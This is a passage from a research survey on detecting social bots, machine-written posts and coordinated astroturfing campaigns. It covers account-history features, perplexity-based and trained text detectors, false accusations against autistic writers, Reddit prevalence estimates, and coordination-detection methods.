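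The researchers trained and tested 11 detectors on the result. One that used only text was right 50.8% of the time, while calling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time. Detectors that used profile data, such as how many posts an account had made and how often it posted, reached 71–78%. The most accurate, at 89.9%, was a graph neural network, a classifier that also uses data on who replied to whom.

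That last result depends heavily on the simulation. The real users had written their comments before the bots existed, so no human ever replied to a bot. A detector could learn to identify bots by their lack of human replies, much as an earlier one could learn to rely on the word "earthquake". Qiao and colleagues recognised this and reversed some of the links to imitate human replies. Accuracy fell at first but recovered when they reversed many more. On a live site, people do reply to bots. Even the Rome accounts, which had no language model, drew replies from dozens of people.

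The simulation may also have made profile data look less useful than it is. Qiao and colleagues could give each bot a human-looking post count and posting rate from the start. A real operator would have to build up that record over months or acquire accounts that already had one.

### Account history as evidence

A language model can rewrite everything an account posts, but it can't change the date the account opened or quickly give it a long record. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, therefore tested how well a detector could do without reading any posts. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One random forest used 24 features of each account's history and profile, including its age, number of followers, posts per day and the structure of its name. Another used 12 simple text features, such as the length of the biography and the number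 of links and hashtags in one tweet. The ROC-AUC was 0.977 for the history and profile features and 0.830 for the text features. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.981.

Katyal then simulated an operator who rewrites posts to look more human, using software to remove surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' tweets. On the accounts held back for this test, the text detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history detector's score stayed at 0.981. When a harsher version replaced the bots' text measurements with values typical of humans, the text detector's score fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

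The history score could not have changed, because none of the 24 features depends on the text of a tweet. Katyal also acknowledges that the experiment did not involve a language model. The text detector was easy to beat because it counted things like hashtags and exclamation marks and saw only one tweet per account.

The score of 0.977 is more informative, but the objections that Hays and colleagues raised apply here too. The dataset dates from 2017–18, and 46% of its human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Since late 2022, people have been able to buy verification on X, so the badge now means much less. Removing the group of features that included the badge lowered the score by only about 0.001, which suggests that the detector didn't depend on it. But prominent people also tend to have old accounts and many followers. The human accounts had gained an average of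 741 followers a day, compared with 9 for the bots. The detector may partly have learned to tell public figures from bots, which is of little use to a moderator of a community with few public figures.

People labelled the accounts after reviewing their profiles, so the detector may also have learned the reviewers' assumptions. Testing on a second labelled dataset would help show whether it did, but Katyal had access only to an unlabelled sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20. The detector scored the account of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, which had 15.3 million followers, as among the least bot-like.

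Even if the results held up elsewhere, account history would not be enough on its own to identify bots. At the standard threshold, the detector caught 88% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans. At those rates, if 0.5% of a forum's accounts were bots, only about 12% of the accounts the detector flagged would be bots. Many of the people it wrongly flagged would probably be newcomers, who, like bots, have young accounts and few followers.

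Katyal also notes that the method would miss operators who build up ordinary-looking activity for years before using an account, and those who buy or steal old accounts. Most accounts in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old, whereas the human accounts in Katyal's data averaged about six and a half. Age alone would have made the fox8 accounts look genuine, though their average of only 74 followers might have looked suspicious.

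### Changes in an account's behaviour

An old account may start to behave differently when someone new takes it over. Katyal gives the example of six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, developed a way to measure such changes:

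1. Software writes the account's history as a string of symbols, with *T* for a post, *r* for a retweet, *p* for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string records what the posts contained, such as text, links or hashtags.
2. It cuts the strings into segments, for example wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour.
3. It measures how far each segment differs from the one before, or from everything before it.
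4. A classifier compares the account's overall pattern of changes with those of labelled accounts.

For the third step, the researchers tried cosine distance and a measure based on file compression. If *C*(*s*) is the size of segment *s* after compression, and *s*₁*s*₂ is the two segments joined together, the distance is

[*C*(*s*₁*s*₂) − min(*C*(*s*₁), *C*(*s*₂))] / max(*C*(*s*₁), *C*(*s*₂)).

When the second segment repeats the first, compressing the two together takes hardly more space than compressing one, so the distance is close to 0. The distance is close to 1 when the segments have no patterns in common.

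Human accounts usually changed by a moderate amount. Bots tended to change either very little, as a program repeating itself would, or very abruptly. In a test on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans, the method scored 86% on the F-measure with only 20 features, while Botometer's fourth version scored 92% with more than 1,000. But the test accounts came from 14 older datasets, several of which contained only bots or only humans. Nearly half the humans came from a collection of celebrities, and nearly half the bots from a collection of accounts that linked to pornographic sites. Separating those groups is probably much easier than finding a bot among a forum's ordinary members.

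The method may be more useful for finding the rest of a campaign that investigators have already partly uncovered. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested it on 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, where accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. Its F-measure averaged 88%, compared with 76% for the best of three methods that look for coordination directly, and it found accounts in several campaigns where comparing retweets found none. However, half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, and the classifier was given the labels of all the others. The patterns also varied between campaigns, so there is less reason to expect the method to detect an entirely new one.

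The method scored 94% on fox8, the only one of these botnets known to use a language model. Two simple methods of detecting coordination scored 99%. One looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts, and the other for accounts that were active at the same times. The fox8 accounts switched between posting, replying and retweeting much as humans did, but differed more from humans in how often they changed the kind of content they posted.

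People's habits change for innocent reasons too, such as a new job or a long break from the site. The symbols record the type of content but not its subject, so a stolen account that moved from gardening tips to parking charges could look unchanged if it kept posting plain text at the same pace. The method also needs enough activity to compare. Ariyarathne and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 20 posts from their bot test, which would rule out any account the parking operator had opened for a single thread.

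## Telling whether a machine wrote a post

The parking operator's five accounts have one reply each, so a moderator has little to examine except the words. Text detectors try to tell from the words alone whether a language model wrote them. They can be very accurate on long texts of a familiar kind, but forum replies are usually short, informal and unlike the texts developers tested the detectors on.

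### Two kinds of text detector

One kind measures how predictable a text is. Chatbots tend to choose words that other language models also rate as likely, whereas people make stranger choices. Fast-DetectGPT, which several studies of Reddit have used, turns this difference into a score. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give the formula, which amounts to four steps:

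1. A language model reads the text up to each word and gives every possible next word a probability.
2. Software adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the words that the writer actually used. Call this total *L*.
3. It calculates the average, *E*, and the variance, *V*, that this total would have if the model picked each word at random according to its own probabilities.
4. The score is (*L* − *E*) / √*V*. A higher score means that the writer chose likely words more consistently, which suggests a machine.

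Suppose a post begins "The council should charge for street" and the model gives "parking" a probability of 60%, "parties" 30% and "lighting" 10%. The logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their weighted average is −0.90. Choosing "parking" therefore adds 0.39 to the top line of the formula, while choosing "lighting" subtracts 1.40. If the probabilities were the same at every word, a writer who always chose the most likely word would score 0.69√*n* after *n* words, or 3.4 for a 25-word reply and 6.9 for a 100-word one. Chance variation in the score stays about the same at any length, so the longer text's score is much easier to distinguish from chance.

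This is the main reason short posts are hard to classify. They also leave less room for style, since a person and a machine might both write "I agree, the buses are too slow". Ibrahim and Zaki didn't score posts under 200 characters.

Binoculars, another detector of this kind, uses two language models. It divides how unlikely the text is under one model by how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. This helps correct for unusual topics, which make both human and machine text look unlikely. Neither detector needs training examples, so neither can pick up the quirks of a training set.

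The other kind of detector is a classifier. Developers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts on the same subjects, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Matching the subjects stops the network from learning to separate the texts by topic, but it may still learn habits specific to those writers and models.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on academic peer reviews. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in its test set, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in a collection of ten other kinds of text. They then trained a classifier on nine of those ten kinds and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. The ROC-AUC averaged 0.93, yet the classifiers gave 60% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.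 The ROC-AUC was still high because it depends only on how the texts are ranked, and most machine-written texts scored even higher than the human ones.

A forum can partly protect itself by using its own older posts to set the detector's threshold. Almost everything members wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is human, so moderators can measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. When Shen and colleagues left out the texts from r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their experiment, the classifier still caught 87% of the machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But that result depends on a threshold that suits the forum, and a fixed threshold from elsewhere could do much worse.

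In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) investigated why detectors fail. They trained classifiers on 30 features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, using two standard text collections. The classifiers had an F-measure of 97% on one collection and 80% on the other, but relied on different features in each. Much of the human text in the first collection came from published fiction or from writers deliberately disguising their style, so a classifier could do well there by learning to recognize fiction rather than human writing in general.

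Frontier models may be better detectors than either kind, since Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could usually name the company behind a machine-written text. But a moderator also needs to know how often a detector mistakes human writing for machine writing, which is a separate question.

### Results on social media posts

The most relevant test is by Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They assembled 263,594 pairs of human and machine-written messages in 17 languages, based on discussions on Reddit and Telegram. They trained several classifiers on part of this material and tested them on users whom the classifiers had not seen. They also tested them on fox8, the botnet that gave itself away by posting ChatGPT's refusals. For comparison, they ran Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a classifier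 that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had built for *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*

The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC. The last two rows are for classifiers made by training two existing neural networks, mBERT and RoBERTa, on the new pairs.

| Detector | Single posts, new data | Single posts, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
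| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| mBERT classifier | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Training on realistic posts clearly helped, but the new classifiers still scored about a quarter of a point lower on single fox8 posts than on their own data. Part of this drop may come from the labels. Yang and Menczer identified fox8 accounts, not individual messages, so some posts counted as machine-written may have had another source.

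Even on familiar data, the detectors scored higher on longer messages. The RoBERTa classifier scored 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150 characters (roughly 25 words), while Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.62 to 0.78. Texts written by the larger of the two generating models were also harder to detect. The RoBERTa classifier scored 0.98 on the smaller model's texts and 0.96 on the larger model's, while Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.74 to 0.63. The trained classifiers performed similarly across most languages, but the RoBERTa classifier scored only 0.73 on Chinese.

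Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the fox8 results, because the botnet is old and was relatively easy to spot. Detectors that do well on it "may struggle significantly" with today's bots. The training pairs will become outdated too, because the models that wrote them are already well behind the best available. The researchers recommend retraining regularly and say nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

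### Judging accounts instead of posts

The last column of the table is much more encouraging than the one before it. A moderator usually wants to judge an account, so a detector can average its scores over all of the account's posts. This helps because a person may by chance write one post that looks machine-written, but will rarely write 20 in a row.

A simple model shows how much averaging should help. Suppose that the scores of human and machine posts follow two normal curves with the same spread, whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. The ROC-AUC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The mBERT classifier's 0.72 on single fox8 posts corresponds to *d*/√2 = 0.583. Averaging *n* independent posts leaves the centres where they are but divides the spread by √*n*, so

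ROC-AUC after *n* posts = Φ(0.583√*n*).

For 20 posts this is Φ(2.61), or about 0.995. When Trokhymovych and colleagues gave the classifier 20 posts per account, they measured about 0.97.

The gap is what one would expect if posts by the same account resemble each other. Someone who writes formal, tidy sentences will do so in most of their posts, so a detector that mistakes one for machine text is likely to mistake the next. Averaging cannot cancel an error that keeps recurring. If *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between accounts, the formula becomes

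ROC-AUC after *n* posts = Φ(0.583 / √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)).

A *ρ* of only about 0.05 reproduces the measured 0.97. At that value, 20 posts by one account carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The 0.05 is a rough figure because scores that don't follow normal curves could also explain some of the gap.

| Posts per account | ROC-AUC if posts were independent | ROC-AUC with *ρ* = 0.05 | Share of machine accounts caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with *ρ* = 0.05 |
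|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 63% |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 86% |

The parking operator's five accounts are in the top row, and a detector this accurate would most likely miss all of them. A moderator who already suspected the five as a group could average their scores as if they were one account, but would first have to find them some other way.

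Even with 20 posts per account, the detector would not be accurate enough to search a whole forum. If campaigns ran 0.5% of the accounts, and the detector caught 63% of those with a 1% false-positive rate, only about 24% of the accounts it flagged would belong to campaigns. The wrongly flagged members would mostly be people whose ordinary style resembles a machine's, and collecting more of their posts would only raise the detector's confidence in the wrong result.

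### How well people can tell

Human readers are an unreliable backup. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people four posts each, one written by a person and three reworked by a language model. The participants were right in 49% of their judgements, or 57% excluding "don't know" answers. They recognised 43% of the reworked posts and wrongly attributed 22% of the human ones to AI, so a reader's suspicion was only weak evidence that a model had reworked a post. Reworked posts are probably harder to spot than posts a model writes from scratch.

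Unexpectedly, participants in this experiment recognised 49% of the posts reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37% of those by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. The larger model was harder to detect for the software that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested. Joos and colleagues suggest that readers may associate the stronger model's polish with AI.

People get somewhat better at spotting machine-written text when they are told whether each guess was right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Those who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. Without feedback, people tended to assume the machine's passage would be stiffer and less readable.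 They made the most errors when they felt most certain, doing worse than chance.

Forum moderators, like the group without feedback, mostly don't learn whether they judged a post correctly. When they remove one they think is AI-written, the author either protests or disappears. They can't tell from either response whether they were right, because an innocent newcomer may leave and a campaign operator may protest.

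Votes don't reliably hide machine-written text either. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared the votes for apparently machine-written and human comments on Reddit, one forum and one month at a time. Of 102 comparisons, 26 showed a consistent difference, and the machine-written comments did better in 25 of those. Ten of the 26 came from a relationship advice forum. The comparison didn't account for topic or for how well known the author was, so it doesn't prove that readers prefer machine text. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on the blogging site Medium, where articles that looked human received nearly twice as many likes.

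### False accusations

If a reader or a detector mistakes a genuine member's post for a machine's, that member can lose their place in the community. Most of the evidence on who is harmed by such mistakes comes from schools. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

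For its own experiment, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with a similar style of post. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, and the autism posts were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The difference grew slightly, with 1.7% of the autism posts flagged and 1.2% of the others.

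This is modest evidence of bias. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, and newer detectors may behave differently. The researchers inferred that people were autistic from the forum they posted in, which makes the comparison less accurate and may hide a larger difference. Some of the later posts may in fact be machine-written. The cause of any bias is also unclear. Such bias is usually attributed to a group writing more predictably, but the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others.

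The gap is small compared with the differences Park and colleagues found between detectors for non-native writers. But even a small gap matters when a platform scans every post. At these rates, a detector would flag 17 of every 1,000 posts of this length from an autism forum, and few of the people who posted them could prove they wrote them.

### How much of Reddit is machine-written

Published estimates for Reddit range from about 1% to 9%. They come from different samples, and from detectors with different errors.

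| Source | Text examined | Result | What is known about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 982,440 comments, January 2022 to July 2024 | The flagged share rose from 1.31% to 2.45% | The detector wrongly flagged 1.70% of human Reddit texts in a test |
| La Cava and colleagues | 9 million long comments in 51 large forums, 2022 to 2024 | Peaks of up to about 9% in single forums in single months | Lowering a strict threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate |
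| Ibrahim and Zaki | 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, 2021–22 compared with 2024–25 | AI-written posts rose 2–3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums | ROC-AUC of 0.88–0.97 for posts but 0.55–0.79 for comments, depending on the model that wrote them |

The figures from Sun and colleagues need correcting before they say anything about prevalence. The detector was already flagging about 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of those flags must have been mistakes. If that error rate persisted, more than half of the comments it flagged in July 2024 were human too. With *f* as the false-positive rate and *c* as the share of machine comments caught, the true share is

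(flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

The true share of machine comments in July 2024 was about 1.2% if the detector caught 98% of them, as its results on its own test data suggest, and about 6% if it caught only 20%. The 6% figure is hard to dismiss because the same detector scored low in tests by Trokhymovych and colleagues, although it was trained on English and those tests were mostly of other languages.

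La Cava and colleagues tried to avoid false positives by setting a very strict threshold for Fast-DetectGPT and testing only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words). The length limit excluded about three quarters of the comments they had collected. The highest shares of tested comments flagged as machine-written were 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 7.7% in a men's fashion forum that July. In r/politics, the share never exceeded 1.3%.

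The r/teenagers figure is doubtful. The detector was flagging comments there before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers found those comments repetitive and lacking punctuation. They suspect that early text-generating tools wrote them. A simpler explanation is that teenagers sometimes post the same word 200 times, and such text is very predictable to a language model.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured how much the average Fast-DetectGPT score changed between two periods in 24 advice forums, such as those for legal or technical questions, relative to hobby forums. They did not label individual posts. If the detector always scores certain writers too high, it does so in both periods, and the error cancels out. The advice forums' scores rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby forums, and GPT-4o text scored 2.48 higher than human text, so the extra share of machine-written posts was 0.053/2.48, or about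 2.1%. Using text from newer models instead of GPT-4o gave estimates of up to 3.4%.

That result is a difference between two groups of forums, so the total in either could be higher. It is also fragile, because average scores fell in both groups between the two periods and the difference comes from a larger fall in the hobby forums. Ibrahim and Zaki found no extra rise for comments, but their detectors could barely distinguish human comments from those by GLM-5.2, the newest model they tried. Binoculars did better than Fast-DetectGPT on comments but reached only 0.70.

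The estimates are more consistent than they seem. An average across Reddit can be 1% or 2% while one forum reaches 8% in one month, and a gap of 2–3 points between advice and hobby forums is consistent with both. The estimates suggest that machines wrote a few percent of the Reddit text that detectors could assess in 2024 and 2025. They provide little evidence about short comments or comments by models that the detectors can't recognise. The most recent data end in November 2025, and the models and people's habits have changed since then.

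Other sites had much more AI-written text than Reddit. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 37% of Medium articles in October 2024. On the question-and-answer site Quora, the figure peaked at 39% in August 2023 and had fallen to about 20% by autumn 2024. False positives can't explain numbers that high, but some of the gap between Medium and Reddit may be an artefact, because articles give a detector far more text than comments do.

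### Machine authorship and campaigns

Most machine-written text on Reddit probably has nothing to do with campaigns. La Cava and colleagues found it mainly in forums for technical knowledge and personal support, and traced it to about 2% of active users. These users typically had a machine write only some of their comments, around a fifth in the later months, which also weakens account-level detection. Under the simple model above, if a machine wrote one in five of an account's posts, averaging 20 of them would give about as much evidence as a single machine-written post.

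Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts in a month. Chatbots wrote 200 of them for ordinary members and five for the parking operator's accounts. A perfect text detector would flag all 205, but only the operator's five, or 2.4%, would belong to the campaign. Improving text detection can't raise that share, because the other 200 posts were also machine-written.

It is unclear what even a perfect detector should flag. Joos and colleagues describe a range of AI involvement. At one end, a person uses a model to think of ideas but writes the post alone. Further along, the model rewrites the person's draft or adds a point the person never made. At the other end, it writes the whole post from a brief instruction. Someone who knows little English might honestly use a model for everything, while an operator might draft one argument and have a model reword it for five accounts. The operator's posts would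 be deceptive even though they contain more human thought.

People can also run a campaign without language models. If the parking company had paid five people to type the same replies, readers would have been just as misled about who supported the charge, but there would have been no machine-written text to detect.

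## Astroturfing and the traces of central direction

If a parking company pays five residents to praise parking charges, and none of them discloses the payment, the company is astroturfing. The term is a pun on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Each resident types a reply from their own account, so bot detectors and sockpuppet investigators would find nothing.

Fact-checkers wouldn't find the campaign either, because everything the residents write could be true. Parking charges may well have cut traffic in other towns, and readers are wrong only about why five people spoke up. Malkamäki and colleagues argue that disinformation research focuses too much on false content and so overlooks campaigns that exaggerate how popular a view is without changing what anyone says about it. Researchers who look for astroturfing therefore mostly study how accounts behave as a group.

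### Why paid supporters behave alike

Keller, Schoch and colleagues explained this group behaviour with the principal-agent problem, an idea from political science, in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2019). The same four researchers developed the argument in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022).

In astroturfing, a principal hires agents to write messages that look as though many people wrote them independently. This takes a lot of effort, because each account needs its own personality and arguments. But the agents may care more about their wages than about the cause, and they know much better than the principal how hard they are working. Unless someone checks their posts closely, which is expensive, they will tend to save effort by copying messages or posting from several accounts at once.

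If this is right, campaign accounts should often post or repost the same message within a short time, and each account's posts should match those of many others in the campaign. The accounts should be busiest during working hours, when someone is supervising. Groups of them should also start and stop posting together as instructions arrive.

Volunteers coordinate too, but they mostly react to each other. Someone sees a friend's message and later posts a reworded version, so the message changes as it spreads over hours or days. Members of both kinds of campaign repost each other heavily, so reposting alone is a poor way to tell the campaigns apart.

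The argument applies best to workers who don't much care about the result, and less to a small team of believers or to staff whose employer reads everything they post. It also assumes that writing twenty different messages is far more work than copying one twenty times, which is much less true now that language models can do the writing.

### A campaign documented in court

In 2012, South Korea's secret service, the NIS, used Twitter accounts to try to influence the presidential election. The account names came from agents' laptops and later appeared in court records, so researchers didn't have to rely on Twitter's judgement or their own. Keller and colleagues found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from the time, about 87 million in all. They compared them with equally large groups of random users, averaging over 5,000 random draws:

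| Number of pairs in which | NIS accounts | Random users | Random users, political tweets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| both posted the same message | 1,093 | under 1 | 2.4 |
| both retweeted the same message | 4,654 | under 1 | 2.6 |
| one retweeted the other | 12,412 | 14 | 23 |

Many of the accounts also followed the same schedule. The largest group started tweeting, or began tweeting far more, on 1 September and stopped on 11 December.

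A search for automated accounts would have missed most of the campaign. One common rule treats any account that posts more than 50 times a day as a bot. It flagged only 94 of the campaign's 702 accounts, roughly the ones that posted news headlines. It also flagged more than 14,000 accounts that probably had nothing to do with the NIS.

Keller and colleagues then used the traces to look for accounts missing from the court's list. They flagged accounts that posted or retweeted the same message as a known account within a minute of it, and accounts that took more than half of their retweets from known accounts. These rules produced 834 suspects. To test the rules, they hid a fifth of the known accounts and checked whether the rules would find them. Over 20 random splits, the rules found 85% of the hidden accounts on average.

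This test measures how many campaign accounts the rules miss, but not how many of the 834 suspects were innocent. "Journalist" was the suspects' most common keyword, and the names of two news agencies were among their top 50. Some suspects may just have been programs that posted headlines as soon as they appeared, although some of the known NIS accounts did that too.

Raising the one-minute limit barely changed the list of suspects until the researchers allowed gaps of nine or ten minutes, when large numbers of ordinary users began to appear on it.

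### The same traces in other countries

For their 2022 comparison, Schoch and colleagues added the campaigns in Twitter's public archive of takedowns, which brought the total to 46. They focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They counted an account as detected if it posted the same message as another account within a minute, or if the two retweeted the same messages within a minute at least ten times. On average, this rule detected 74% of a campaign's accounts.

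To measure false positives, the researchers collected ordinary users from the countries that several of the campaigns targeted. They matched these users to the campaign accounts by how much they tweeted and, for a harder test, chose users who had joined the same debates. Russia's Internet Research Agency was a company that employed people to run fake accounts. In its campaign aimed at Americans, the rule detected more than 80% of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary American users. The Russian accounts formed one connected network, even though some posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters.

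If the rule caught 74% of campaign accounts at a 1% false-positive rate, and campaigns ran 0.5% of a forum's accounts, about 27% of the accounts it flagged would belong to campaigns. The real figure could be lower, because each comparison group was only as large as the campaign, and an account in a larger crowd has more chances to match someone by accident. This may be why the Korean search, which covered millions of tweets, began to flag ordinary users once the time limit reached about ten minutes, while the researchers in the later comparison thought any limit under eight hours reasonable. A moderator could reduce the share of false matches by ignoring isolated pairs, since campaign accounts formed large connected groups and ordinary users formed small ones at most.

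The campaigns were also most active during the working day, when ordinary users were less active, and became quieter on the target country's days off. For campaigns associated with Iran and the United Arab Emirates, the quiet day was Friday. Schoch and colleagues don't treat this pattern as proof against any single account, because many people post from work.

They describe the traces as universal, which is probably too strong. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* looked at accounts that shared the same links. Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no more coordination over short periods than ordinary users did, although later campaigns from both countries showed more. The 2019 accounts may have copied each other's text, so both results can be right, but an investigator who checked only links would have missed them.

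Campaigns can also change their tactics. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) describes a Saudi campaign whose accounts posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and relied more on shared links and hashtags. The researchers trained a classifier to judge whether a whole community's activity over a week looked like a state campaign. Its F-measure was 98% on later activity by campaigns it had learned from, but 71% on new ones. In the test on new campaigns, a quarter of the communities were campaigns, and 60% of the classifier's flags were correct. When only a tenth were campaigns, and the classifier had fewer to learn from, that fell to 28%.

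### Finding groups without known members

The Korean search started from a list of known accounts, which a forum moderator rarely has. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method that needs no list and no training data:

1. The investigator chooses a kind of action that independent people would seldom have in common, such as retweeting the same posts, and software lists each account's actions. It drops accounts with too few actions to compare.
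2. Rare actions get more weight. A common choice is ln(*N*/*n*), the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts *N* divided by the number *n* that took the action.
3. Software computes the similarity between every two accounts. With cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used to compare writing styles, the result runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same pattern of actions.
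4. It keeps only the strongest links, for example the top 0.5%.
5. Accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other accounts, form a group.

The second step makes a large difference. Imagine a forum with 1,000 active members, where 500 commented in a thread about a flood and only five in a thread about parking permits on one street. The flood thread has a weight of ln(2), or 0.69, and the permit thread has a weight of ln(200), or 5.30. Suppose two members both commented in the flood thread, and each also commented in a different thread as obscure as the permit one. Their similarity is

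0.69² / (0.69² + 5.30²) = 0.02.

Now suppose two members both commented in the permit thread, and each also commented in a different thread as popular as the flood one. Their similarity is

5.30² / (0.69² + 5.30²) = 0.98.

Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.5, because each pair has one thread in common out of two.

Pacheco and colleagues used the method on several kinds of action. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they looked for accounts that posted the same pictures and found three main groups, totaling 315 accounts. One supported the protests and two opposed them. The method doesn't reveal whether any of these groups had a sponsor. It did find accounts that bot detectors would miss. In two of the three datasets with Botometer scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

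A cut-off such as the top 0.5% leaves some links even where there is no campaign. Iannucci and colleagues raised a similar objection to clustering in general. Pacheco and colleagues suggest, but had not yet tried, shuffling the actions among the accounts many times and keeping only links too strong to arise from the shuffling. The method also needs accounts to be reasonably active. Their study of retweets excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets, and a similar rule would drop all five of the parking company's residents if they had posted only one reply each.

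### How many shared minutes are suspicious

Posting times can also reveal a group. A day has 1,440 minutes. If two independent accounts each post 20 times a day at random minutes, the number of minutes they share will average

20 × 20 / 1,440 = 0.28 a day,

or about one every four days. Ten shared minutes in a single day therefore need an explanation. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. Even a forum with 100,000 such accounts, and so 5 billion pairs, would produce a case less than once in 200 days. Three shared minutes are much weaker evidence. About one pair in 400 would have them on any given day, which is more than 10 million pairs across the forum.

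The length of the window also matters. A day has only 48 half-hours, so the same two accounts would produce 20 × 20 / 48, or about 8.3, coincidences a day. Pacheco and colleagues used half-hour windows to look for accounts working together to promote cryptocurrencies, because shorter windows gave too few matches. They found such accounts, but much of what remained after filtering was unrelated spam and advertising.

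These figures hold only if people post at random times, which they don't. If both accounts post only between 6 and 10 in the evening, the average rises from 0.28 shared minutes a day to 1.7. Breaking news has an even larger effect. Two football fans who each post ten times in the half hour after a match will share about 3.3 minutes, so after three matches they will probably have shared ten, even if they have never heard of each other.

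Giving more weight to rare actions removes some of these coincidences, because posting in the same minute as thousands of other people then counts for little. It helps much less when the news matters only to a small group, such as fans of one band or people affected by one tax.

### Fans and protesters who look like campaigns

Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021), in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, looked for coordination among the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most during the 2019 British general election. They compared which tweets the accounts had shared and found seven groups. The most tightly coordinated group consisted of 101 accounts protesting against the "loan charge", a retrospective tax. As far as the researchers could tell, these were genuine activists.

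To separate harmful groups from harmless ones, Hristakieva and colleagues ran a propaganda classifier on each group's tweets. The tax protesters scored lowest. Among people urging tactical votes against the Conservatives, the most coordinated accounts scored highest, which the researchers took as a sign of harm. But the classifier measures how people argue, which is poor evidence of whether anyone is paying them. The tactical voting group's tweets included insults aimed at Boris Johnson and ordinary reasons for voting Labour, and real voters write both. A sponsor could also tell its workers to be polite.

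Vargas and colleagues' classifier made similar mistakes, repeatedly flagging members of the US Congress as a state campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address, and British members of parliament around Remembrance Sunday. Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are a poor stand-in for ordinary users, partly because staff often run their accounts. As a fairer test, they used a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and found about as little coordination as among random users. However, people who write personal messages are unlikely to post identical ones, so the result doesn't show that activists who share a script would avoid being mistaken for a coordinated campaign.

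In another of Pacheco and colleagues' datasets, the largest group on one day consisted of 404 accounts calling for stricter gun laws. They had all tweeted through an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts' owners had presumably agreed to this, so their coordination, though real, is weak evidence of astroturfing.

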